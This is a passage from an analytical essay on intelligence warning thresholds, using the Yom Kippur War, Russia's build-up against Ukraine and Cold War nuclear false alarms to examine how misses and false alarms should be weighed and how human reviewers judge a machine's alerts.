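|---|---|---|
| Loose setting | 25 | 20 |
| Strict setting | 41 | 5 |
| No alarm at all | 100 | 10 |

When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the loose setting is the best choice despite its 20 false alerts. When a miss is only ten times as bad, the strict setting is much better, and the loose one is worse than having no alarm. The loose setting becomes better than the strict one when a miss is more than about 54 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who sets the threshold without asking ministers how they weigh misses against false alarms therefore makes a policy decision for them, probably without realizing it.

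### What the rule assumes

The rule requires a probability, but the island's software produces only an index, so nobody can know whether a score of 70 corresponds to a probability of 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

It also treats *M* as the harm that a timely alert would prevent, which may be far less than the total harm of a blockade. If the smaller state has no ships to send and no allies to call on, an alert prevents very little and the threshold should be high. Finally, it assumes that a correct alert has no drawbacks. If the response is expensive whether or not the warning is right, the calculation must include that expense.

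The rule also assumes that each alert is independent of the others. In practice, the fifth mobilisation in a year does more harm than the first, because employers want their workers back and people stop believing the warnings. The rule also leaves out the rival's choices, except for any chance of provocation included in *F*. A response might deter a blockade that would otherwise have happened. A rival that worked out the threshold could stay just below it, or keep crossing it to wear the defenders out.

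The harm from misses and false alarms is hard to estimate. A government learns how much harm a miss does only after one has happened, and it may never learn how much a false alarm did, since the main damage may be to the rival's opinion of its intentions. The people who issue warnings also face personal risks that differ from the country's. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that in 1973 a superior branded an Israeli lieutenant colonel an "alarmist" for taking a warning of war seriously. Zeira, who had thought war unlikely, lost his job after it came. An analyst who knows both stories might lean toward or against issuing a warning for reasons that have little to do with what is best for the country.

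Still, a rough estimate is useful. If ministers can agree only that a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold lies between about 1 and 9 per cent. That range is wide, but all of it is far below "more likely than not", the standard officials often seem to apply.

### Israel in 1973

In 1973 Israel depended on warning more than most countries. About 80 per cent of its army were reservists, according to Brookings, and military intelligence had promised in writing in 1972 to give five or six days' notice of an attack. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev 1996), a study by an Israeli colonel, notes that the Agranat Commission, the official postwar inquiry, found no grounds for an absolute guarantee of warning.

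In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, Israel's best source in Egypt, warned that war would begin in mid-May. He was the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Gamal Abdel Nasser and had access to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. Israeli military intelligence rated the probability of an attack "very low". In the usual account, the army still called up some reservists and moved a few units forward, and no attack came. Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026), by retired Greek intelligence officer Konstantinos Nizamis, argues that the alert cost Israel millions, embarrassed the government and made later warnings less credible. On this view, the false alarm contributed to Israel's failure to anticipate the attack in October.

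*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) seriously challenges that account. It uses minutes of government and general staff meetings to argue that Israel's leaders did not regard war as imminent that spring. According to the article, the army called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The government's main decision was to tell the army to be ready for war by the end of the summer. The decision was remarkably well timed, but the army failed to act on it.

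If the article is right, there was hardly an alert in the spring to discredit later ones. But the events of that spring may still have affected judgments in October. On 3 October Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, assured the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the risk of war was low, and reminded her that his service had been right in May. Its correct prediction of peace in May was very weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who always predicted peace would have been right too.

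Since May, Syria had also gone from about 250 to 850 tanks near the front, and from two to 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles. Egypt had left artillery and bridging equipment near the Suez Canal after its spring exercise instead of taking them back to barracks. The American view was much the same as the Israeli one. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) notes that Sadat had "cried wolf" repeatedly over the previous two years. A US estimate in May had found his threats consistent both with preparing to fight and with pressing for a settlement, so the threats alone had a likelihood ratio close to 1. On 4 October American analysts still thought a major war unlikely in the immediate future.

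Shalev called the risk "low", and Israeli leaders mostly treated that as a reason not to mobilise. Under the cost rule, a low risk could still have justified mobilising. The war killed 2,656 Israelis and wounded 7,250, and a few days of mobilisation would have done far less harm. If a miss was 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a 5 per cent chance of war was five times the level that justified calling up the reserves. On 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the people who received the official estimate did not know this.

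General David Elazar, the chief of staff, came closest to applying such a rule. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* says he put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front lines, even though military intelligence thought war extremely unlikely. Gat's INSS paper says an armoured brigade sent to the Golan Heights helped save the area by raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. It gives equal credit to a reserve brigade that the army had moved to a more forward camp during the spring alert. Even if the spring warning was false, part of the response to it was useful five months later.

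These measures were not enough, because Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, overestimated how long the regular army could hold out without reserves. In the cost rule, this means they underestimated *M*. Chorev likewise attributes the delay largely to confidence that Israel could absorb an attack without excessive losses.

In the last hours before the attack, Israeli leaders held back partly because of how others might react to a visible response. Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* reports that Marwan's final warning reached Israel at 4 a.m. on 6 October, ten hours before the attack, and that the call-up of reserves began about five hours later. Meir and Dayan rejected a pre-emptive air strike, partly for fear of losing American support. Commanders also delayed moving tanks to their forward positions near the canal, because Egypt might have mistaken the move for an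 Israeli attack. By then the warning was nearly certain and would have passed any reasonable threshold. The leaders were worried about harm that responding would do to Israel even if the warning was right, which the simple rule does not include.

Israel could have set its threshold for mobilising as low as a 1 per cent chance of war. Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, thought that a vulnerable state should mobilise when in doubt, even at very high cost, provided that soldiers do not relax during frequent mobilisations and analysts work out detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones. Both conditions are difficult to meet. Gat objects that Israel cannot keep its reserves under arms for long, and that Egypt could have exploited such a policy by holding an exercise every few weeks. Mobilising when in doubt is right for a single warning, but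 a clever opponent may bankrupt a government that follows this rule mechanically.

A bad miss can also push the threshold too low. When Sadat flew to Israel for peace talks in 1977, Israeli military intelligence still thought the visit might be part of a deception. Nizamis goes much further and argues that the trauma of 1973 led Israel to exaggerate the threat from Iran for decades, up to the war of February 2026. The general idea is plausible, but a causal chain spanning fifty years is very hard to demonstrate, and he accepts that his findings on 2026 are provisional.

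### Russia and Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

The American warnings about Ukraine followed a similar sequence of an alert in spring, no war, and then a real attack, but Washington relaxed its vigilance much less in between.

In late March 2021, as Russian forces gathered near the border, US European Command raised its watch level for Ukraine to "potential imminent crisis", its highest setting. *EUCOM raises threat level for Ukraine as Russia builds up forces* (Vandiver, 2021) quotes a Pentagon spokesman explaining that a watch level helps a commander track a threat and alert decision-makers. Raising the level directs attention but does not by itself deploy troops, so a false alarm does little harm and the threshold can be low.

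Outside analysts were calmer. Clark (2021), in *Russia in Review*, judged on 1 April that the deployments probably did not mean military action was imminent. This was compatible with the raised watch level, because a general who agrees that an invasion is unlikely, with say a 5 per cent chance, should still watch more closely.

The evidence was ambiguous. CSIS's *Unpacking the Russian Troop Buildup along Ukraine’s Border* cites estimates of more than 100,000 Russian troops near Ukraine and in Crimea, and notes that they stayed for over five weeks, much longer than Russia's largest annual exercises. Satellite images from 10 April showed tank battalions, rocket launchers and a field hospital at Pogonovo, a training ground near Voronezh. The layout suggested readiness but did not clearly indicate attack or defence. Supplies were thin enough that a brigade there might have needed more every one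 or two days in combat.

Copple counts the field hospitals of February 2022 as tactical warning. They stood closer to the border than the earlier one at Pogonovo, which was about 250 kilometres from territory that Ukraine controlled. Even so, a checklist entry for "field hospital deployed" would have been ticked in both years, although only the 2022 deployment was followed by an invasion.

American intelligence suggested that Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action. According to Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), an account based on more than 100 interviews, Biden was alarmed enough to call Putin and propose a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day Russia announced that the exercise was over.

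It is still unclear whether the spring alert was a false alarm. Biden's offer may have deterred an attack, or Putin may never have intended one that spring. Some CIA analysts later concluded that he had probably decided on a full invasion in the first half of 2020, though the agency never established the date. If they are right, the alert was right about his intention but ten months early.

CSIS pointed out at the time that the weapons and equipment of one Russian army would stay at Pogonovo until the autumn, which would greatly shorten the time needed to return. Egypt had also left its bridging equipment by the canal. In both cases the danger seemed to end with the exercise, but the later attack needed less preparation and therefore gave less warning. When no attack follows an alert, analysts should check which forces and equipment are still in place.

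The second build-up began in September 2021. By November the CIA's director, William Burns, had flown to Moscow, spoken to Putin by phone and told Biden that he thought Putin would invade. The British agreed, but most other European governments did not, and many Ukrainian leaders thought the Americans were exaggerating.

The French ambassador in Kyiv at the time told the interviewers that his side had the same information about the troops but differed about "what was in Putin's head". A British official said the Europeans began by asking why Putin would invade, while the British began by asking why he wouldn't. In the odds formula, this is a difference in the prior. If the build-up were 50 times as likely under a planned invasion as under a bluff, an analyst who initially put the chance of invasion at 20 per cent would raise it to 93 per cent, while one who started at 1 per cent would raise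 it to 34 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the decision to take precautions did not have to depend on the argument about what Putin was thinking. At 34 per cent, the sceptic still thinks an invasion unlikely, but his estimate is far above a threshold of 1 or even 9 per cent, so he can reasonably prepare for one without changing his mind.

The harm that an alert or a military response could cause was a better reason to hesitate. Volodymyr Zelensky feared that public talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and suspected that this was Putin's actual plan, in which case a public alert would have helped Russia. Some NATO members worried that a strong military posture would provoke the invasion it was meant to prevent. Memories of the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003 made European officials even less willing to trust American warnings. These concerns were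 reasonable, but Zelensky's applied mainly to public warnings. It was a much weaker argument against quiet preparation, which some Ukrainian military and intelligence officers eventually undertook on a small scale without telling him.

The Americans estimated the probability of war well, but they also misjudged *M*. They expected a quick Russian victory, at least at first, and so underestimated what preparation was worth. When Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, asked for more and better weapons in November 2021, the Pentagon refused. Reznikov compared the refusal to declining to buy expensive medicine for a neighbour with three days to live. If Ukraine was bound to lose, preparation could prevent little, and even an accurate warning would hardly change what anyone should do.

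European services that doubted the warning correctly thought the Russian force was too small to occupy a hostile country, and the head of Polish foreign intelligence observed that the troops in Belarus lacked fuel, ammunition and training. They inferred that Putin would not attempt a plan so likely to fail, as Israel had once inferred about Sadat. Nasha Niva recounts that the French and German leaders each travelled to Moscow as late as February to try to dissuade Putin, while several embassies were leaving Kyiv.

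### Waiting for unambiguous warning

Copple concludes from cases like these that governments should stop making plans that depend on "unambiguous warning", the American term for the final stage of warning, when it is supposedly clear that war is coming. She once watched a group of US officers try to define the term, and after more than 90 minutes they disagreed more than when they started.

Copple notes that intelligence agencies attach low, moderate or high confidence to their judgements, and that people outside intelligence often hear "high confidence" as certainty. She also points out that an opponent can deliberately create ambiguity. In 1973, Egypt only had to supply enough evidence against an attack to delay Israel's call-up; it did not need to hide its army. Israel watched Egyptian airfields because it expected Egypt to follow its doctrine and open a war with a large bombing campaign.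 Egypt had dropped that part of its doctrine, so the sign Israel would have considered unambiguous was never going to appear.

Pearl Harbor is her other main case. On 27 November 1941 the US Navy warned its commanders that Japan might attack in any direction. Japan then changed its radio call signs, and its carriers went silent. About an hour before the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft, but the duty officer told them to ignore it because he took the planes for American bombers. The two senior commanders in Hawaii could have acted on the information they had, but they waited for more to remove the remaining doubt.

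Under the cost rule, a commander who waits for 95 per cent certainty before acting treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. That ratio is absurdly high for putting extra aircraft on patrol over Hawaii in December 1941, but it may be too low for bombing another country's fleet in port. Copple's argument is therefore very strong for precautions and weaker for irreversible actions.

Richard Betts similarly argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that ambiguous evidence rules out certainty and that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot fix this. Gat lists thirteen wars that began with an attempt at strategic surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and finds that every attempt succeeded. The list defines "surprise" broadly enough to include China's entry into the Korean War, which an American committee had judged likely beforehand.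 But even if only half the entries are fair examples, countries that wait to be sure will usually be too late.

Copple wants planners to act on ambiguous warning, judged by the enemy's posture and readiness for war. Her evidence does not establish when a warning is too ambiguous to act on. She writes that for every Ukraine there have been dozens of failures like Pearl Harbor, but she does not count the build-ups that caused alarm and were not followed by an attack. Gat's list also omits these cases, although he accepts that reading a build-up as a bluff is often correct. Without a count of them, nobody can calculate a false-positive rate, and a policy of acting on every ambiguous build-up looks better than it is.

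The gap matters most in the gray zone, where the rival's posture is almost always ambiguous. Chinese warships and coastguard cutters are near Taiwan every day, in positions from which they could begin a quarantine. If Taiwan's planners followed Copple's advice without deciding which changes in posture count, and how much each one raises the probability of a quarantine, they would have grounds for an alert every day.

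## Nuclear false alarms and the checks that caught them

In 1979, American missile-warning crews had to check a possible attack on North America about every five days, and none of the attacks was real. The crews sorted these alarms through a series of escalating telephone conferences, so only a few reached senior officials. The alarms were tactical warning because they concerned missiles that might already be in flight, but they are the best-documented cases of people checking a machine's alarm when accepting a false one or dismissing a real one could be disastrous.

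### The conference ladder

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. In their investigation for the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this use of two different physical effects an important cross-check.

Four command posts shared the results. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way. Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a conference, and the alarm could then escalate by two more steps.

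| Conference | Who took part | What led to it | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | A possibly threatening detection | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | NORAD's commander saw a possible threat | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | The threat persisted | 0 | 0 |

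There were also 3,703 routine display conferences in those 18 months, for natural phenomena and changes to the sensors. Of the 147 possible threats, about one in 37 led to a threat assessment conference. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how false alarms could start a war, and its supplement has figures for a longer period. From 1977 to 1983, each year had 43 to 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences.

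*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, adds a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, because William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote that same day in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that the alarm had not reached the level of a threat assessment conference.

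In effect, the threshold at each step of the ladder followed the cost rule, low for a call between duty officers and high for waking the president.

According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom thought the rules required the Pentagon duty officer to bring in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but the officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

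The radar had picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a high-confidence track that also turned out to be a falling space object. Both radars had detected real objects, but high confidence in a track was little help in judging whether the object was a missile. The duty officer was right to wait, but if the missile had been real, waiting would have used up minutes when leaders had only four or five.

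### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Five weeks later, a simulated Soviet attack from a software test on NORAD's computers somehow passed into the live warning display. Screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles in all. Defence secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a secret memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). He wrote that the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, which would have arrived in less than the half-hour or so that missiles from Soviet silos needed.

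Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed problems within a minute because they also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected no attack. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. In both sources, NORAD concluded that no attack was under way, though by some accounts it concluded after those eight minutes that one was.

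Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. Popular accounts describe a larger response. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says nuclear bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but his version is more likely because it matches a diplomatic account from the time, cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*.

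The familiar story that someone loaded the wrong tape is also inaccurate, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and received a reply that one State Department adviser considered gratuitously insulting.

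Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat. But the following March, during another test, an operator's mistake caused a satellite ground station in Australia to send test data as real, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. The test team recognised the error, and the alarm went no higher than a display conference. NORAD eventually got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million.

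AI could repeat the 1979 mistake of treating an exercise as real, even if no one connects the wrong computer. An article in *Eurasia Review* describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing and a third retrieves the briefing as background. By then, the "exercise" label has been lost. Radar would soon show that there had been no missile strike, but no sensor could disprove a fictional report that a rival's cabinet had approved a blockade.

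### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The display cleared, but soon it showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed submarine-launched missiles too. A real submarine attack might have left only minutes to act.

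All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. By then SAC's duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines. The ladder of conferences did not prevent this because he gave the order almost immediately, before any conference had met.

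The ladder then caused an unnecessary takeoff. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

Engineers recreated the computer set-up to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced another false warning of an attack. Bomber crews started their engines again. The military's log, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, also records a smaller version of the problem on 28 May.

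The repairs were mostly simple. NORAD had been unable to see the messages it was sending to the other posts, so engineers gave it a display of them. They also changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. This made a needless alert less likely but took time that the crews might need to escape a real attack. For that reason, Hart and Goldwater thought the original precaution had been prudent.

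A well-known anecdote probably belongs to the June 1980 alarm. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Brzezinski was woken at 3 a.m. with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then told there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. In 2012 the National Security Archive placed these calls in November 1979, whereas Kimball places them in June 1980. June fits better because a chip that turns zeros into 2s could readily produce 2,200, although 250 doesn't fit that pattern.

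### 26 September 1983: five missiles

There is much less evidence about the Soviet alarm of 1983, and it depends heavily on the later recollections of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes the alarm to a new network of warning satellites. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off clouds looked like the glow of missile engines.

The computer reported five missiles from the United States. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports Petrov's recollection that it gave the warning its "highest" level of confidence, while a siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". He had only minutes to advise his superiors, and ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. He reported a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. He later explained that he distrusted the new system and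 that a real American first strike would hardly begin with five missiles. Little is publicly known about what Soviet nuclear forces did during the alarm.

The evidence does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often say he did. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, writes that a computer in his place would have followed protocol, and that some analysts think war might then have started. But Petrov's job was to report an attack, and he had no authority to launch missiles. Before any launch, his superiors and then the Soviet leaders would also have had to believe the warning, perhaps even after radars had failed to find any missiles. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equal to an American threat assessment conference that went no further.

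Petrov's decision still removed a serious risk, although nobody can say whether it prevented a war. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the KGB was looking for signs of a surprise attack through Operation RYAN, so a report of incoming missiles would have reached leaders who were already worried.

### 25 January 1995: a Norwegian rocket

In 1995, a large scientific rocket launched from Norway looked to Russian radar crews like the start of an American attack, possibly a Trident missile from a submarine. In their model, Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian leaders would have at most a minute to make a considered decision before a submarine attack, compared with a best guess of 11 minutes for missiles from American silos.

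The main check was continued tracking, which showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had, by most accounts, given notice of the launch, but like the 2019 note about the Iranian school, the notice had not reached the people who needed it.

President Boris Yeltsin said the launch had led him to activate Russia's mobile nuclear command system, according to Kimball's article, republished by Global Issues as *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The incident ended without a Russian launch.

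This was apparently the only one of the four alarms to reach a head of state, and Barrett and colleagues compare it to a missile attack conference at which leaders decided not to retaliate. But activating a command system only lets leaders communicate and give orders, so it does not show that anyone proposed a launch or that Yeltsin seriously considered one. Some accounts put Russia minutes from nuclear war, but those minutes were the time available for a decision and don't indicate how likely he was to launch.

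### Why the checks worked, and how they could fail

Independent sensors provided the strongest protection in the American cases. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false indication in one half-hour out of every 1,000. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so each sensor would produce about 18 false indications a year. If their errors are independent, both would give a false indication in the same half-hour only one time in a million, or about once in 57 years.

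Requiring two sensors to confirm an attack also makes misses more common. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of real attacks, and they fail independently, both will detect only about 90 per cent. The requirement therefore nearly doubles the share of missed attacks, from 5 to almost 10 per cent.

The arithmetic depends on the sensors staying separate until someone compares them. In November 1979 and June 1980, a false attack appeared on NORAD's processed output, and officers could compare it with data that had travelled by another route. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false positives and speed up confirmation in nuclear warning by combining readings from many sensors. They may well be right, but if the combined picture replaces the separate feeds, officers will have nothing to compare it with, and the remaining errors will be harder to catch.

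The size of an apparent attack is a less reliable test of whether it is real. Five missiles looked like too few for a real attack in 1983, but the false attack in November 1979 was as large as planners expected a real one to be. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify it as false. The test depends on a theory of how the enemy would begin a war, and an enemy who knew the theory could get a real attack dismissed by starting with only five missiles. Israel relied on such a theory in 1973, when it expected Egypt to begin with a large bombing campaign.

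Petrov and the Pentagon duty officer of October 1979 both used their own judgement when a machine reported high confidence. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people do not always do this. Too much doubt is also dangerous. Hart and Goldwater found an air of confusion at the command posts even after the crews had dismissed the June data, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. They wanted crews to balance checklists with judgement. They also wanted the people who decide whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who respond to it.

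### When strategic warning weakens the checks

None of the American alarms described here came during an acute nuclear crisis, when the rules for confirming an attack could be looser. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment.

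If intelligence agencies had already warned that an attack was likely, one false indication from a satellite or radar could then be enough to produce a high-confidence assessment. With the invented error rates above, false high-confidence assessments would rise from about one every 57 years to about 35 a year while the warning lasted. The real figures would differ, but the increase shows how much protection the second sensor provides.

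Blair also wrote that NORAD worried about sabotage and was prepared, in a nuclear crisis, to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. That might catch an enemy who disabled the radars first, but it would also make an ordinary breakdown count as evidence of an attack.

Relaxing the rules in a crisis has some logic, because attacks are more likely then. But a strategic warning should not be counted as another sensor reading. It may be evidence that a rival is preparing to attack, but it is not evidence that a missile has been launched. A mistaken AI warning about a rival's intentions could therefore make a later missile alarm more dangerous, even if the AI is not connected to any nuclear system.

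### What near misses cannot establish

After the 1979 alarm, Brown concluded that the warning system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". The political scientist Scott Sagan was much less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officials might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time or relations had been worse. He also objected that by blaming cheap chips and wrong tapes, officials avoided examining how they had designed the system.

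Brown was right about what happened that morning, but his conclusion needs far more evidence than a few alarms can provide. Barrett and colleagues show how little one case establishes. Let *p* be the probability that leaders would launch in response to a convincing false alarm during a calm period. They start by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. They then add one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket, which ended without a launch. The updated distribution is:

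*f*(*p*) = 2(1 − *p*)

The distribution has an average of one third, and its middle 90 per cent runs from about 3 to 78 per cent. Ten similar cases without a launch would lower the average to about 8 per cent. Barrett and colleagues found no applicable case for a US-Russian crisis, so they treated every value as equally likely.

Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further. None of the alarms of 1979 to 1995 led to nuclear war, and if one had, historians might not have survived to study it. The record is also incomplete. The public did not learn of the American alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012, and much less is known about Soviet and Russian alarms.

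Hellman, a Stanford engineer, tries to estimate the annual risk of nuclear war only to the nearest factor of ten, or more roughly if necessary. According to RAND, the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

The American record also cannot show how reliably the system would catch a real attack, and missing one is the error that worries a defender most. A series of conferences that dismissed every alarm would have resolved all 147 possible threats correctly too. Soviet test launches showed that the sensors could detect real missiles, but no real attack has tested whether the conferences would recognise one in time.

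### Where the comparison with gray-zone warning breaks down

The alarm of 15 March 1980 most resembles a gray-zone alert among these cases, because the event was real but its purpose was in doubt. Soviet submarines launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of their training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which was enough to prompt a threat assessment conference.

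More tracking can distinguish a training launch from an attack because a missile's path soon shows where it will land. In the island exercise, however, a second satellite would reveal almost nothing more about the rival's purpose. The closest equivalent to an independent sensor would be evidence about that purpose from a different source, such as the food-safety agency's letter about the fish.

A missile alarm can also be checked against the predicted time of impact. In October 1979 that time passed and nothing had hit the sea off Oregon. The island's government can make a similar check on the tenth day, when the exercise should end, but by then a blockade could already be in place. NORAD could trace a false alarm to a faulty chip and repair it, but the island's analysts might never learn whether their alert was false, even if the fleet went home.

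But governments usually have days to check a gray-zone warning. They can ask the rival for an explanation, consult allies and send someone to the fish dock, none of which Petrov could do in the minutes he had. They can also begin quiet preparations while they investigate. The rival can use the same days to move more ships into place, so the extra time helps only if the government uses it.

Nuclear warning is also a poor guide to how certain a gray-zone alert should be, since even the US military uses different standards for different missiles. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) examines a 2011 US procedure, which may since have changed. The procedure requires warnings of a nuclear attack on North America to be unambiguous, but it accepts more false reports of short-range missiles fired at troops abroad so that the troops can take cover sooner. A false report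 of that kind sends soldiers to a shelter for a few minutes. A false gray-zone alert that calls ministers to an evening meeting is much closer in its consequences to that than to a nuclear launch.

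## How people judge a machine's warning

The duty officer who receives the island's score of 74 has more time than a missile-warning crew and can call colleagues. She may find a bad weight or a miscounted ship by rereading the four indicators behind the score, but this gives her no new evidence about what the rival is planning.

### What a reviewer can add

New evidence has to come from a source the software did not use, such as the food-safety agency's letter about the fish. The officer can ask shipping companies whether anyone has told them to stay away after the tenth day. An allied agency's report may also help, unless it uses the same ship-tracking feed.

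An officer alerted that a fleet is preparing a blockade can test the alert against another explanation, such as a training exercise. If she considers only a blockade, nearly everything will seem to confirm it. If the fleet is training, its supply ships should carry about ten days of fuel and food, and its crews may have leave booked for the following week. Preparations for a blockade should include more fuel, relief crews and perhaps a draft notice to merchant shipping. Landing ships fit both explanations, so her time is better spent checking the supplies.

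An officer who checks a machine's warning also needs the authority to act on what she finds. In October 1979 the Pentagon duty officer could hold back a "high confidence" missile track while he waited for a second radar. An officer who must forward every alert within ten minutes cannot hold one back, however good her judgement is.

The person reviewing the software's alerts should also have authority over cases it did not flag. If she can only cancel alerts, her review may reduce false alarms but cannot catch a threat the software missed, such as a blockade disguised as the usual autumn exercise. To catch these, someone has to check a sample of the cases that scored low, or an analyst with a worrying report has to be able to send it up without an alert from the software.

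### The reviewer in numbers

At the loose setting, the island's software produces on average 0.95 true alerts and about 20 false ones over 1,000 days. Suppose a careful reviewer passes 90 per cent of the true alerts and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones. A deferential reviewer passes the same share of true alerts but rejects only half of the false ones, because she usually assumes the software has detected something. A sceptical reviewer, tired of false alarms, passes only half of the true alerts but rejects 99 per cent of the false ones.

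| | No reviewer | Careful | Deferential | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts passed on | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| False alerts passed on | about 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 4.5% | 30% | 8% | 70% |
| Chance of missing the blockade | 5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 52.5% |
| Average loss, if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm | 25 | 16 | 24 | 53 |

The careful reviewer raises the share of true alerts from 4.5 to 30 per cent because she has evidence that the software lacked. The strict setting did slightly better, at about 38 per cent, but it missed 40 per cent of blockades, compared with her 14.5 per cent. Her approval of an alert has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90 divided by 10), while the deferential reviewer's has a ratio of only 1.8. With a deferential reviewer, the government loses almost as much as it would with no reviewer, yet ministers may believe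 that a person has checked the alert properly.

The sceptical reviewer misses more than half of the blockades, and with the weights assumed here the government would be better off without her. Ministers would probably still like her best, because 70 per cent of the warnings she sends them are real. If a miss were only ten times as bad as a false alarm, she would do less harm than the deferential reviewer, so reviewers as well as engineers need to know how ministers weigh the two mistakes.

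If two careful reviewers make their mistakes independently, adding the second could raise the share of alerts that are true to about 79 per cent, but it would also mean missing 23 per cent of blockades.

Officers can learn little from experience about how to judge these alerts. An officer who rejected every alert would have roughly an even chance of finishing a two-year posting without missing a real one.

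### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Alarm fatigue occurs when people who have heard many false alarms respond to new ones more slowly or stop responding.

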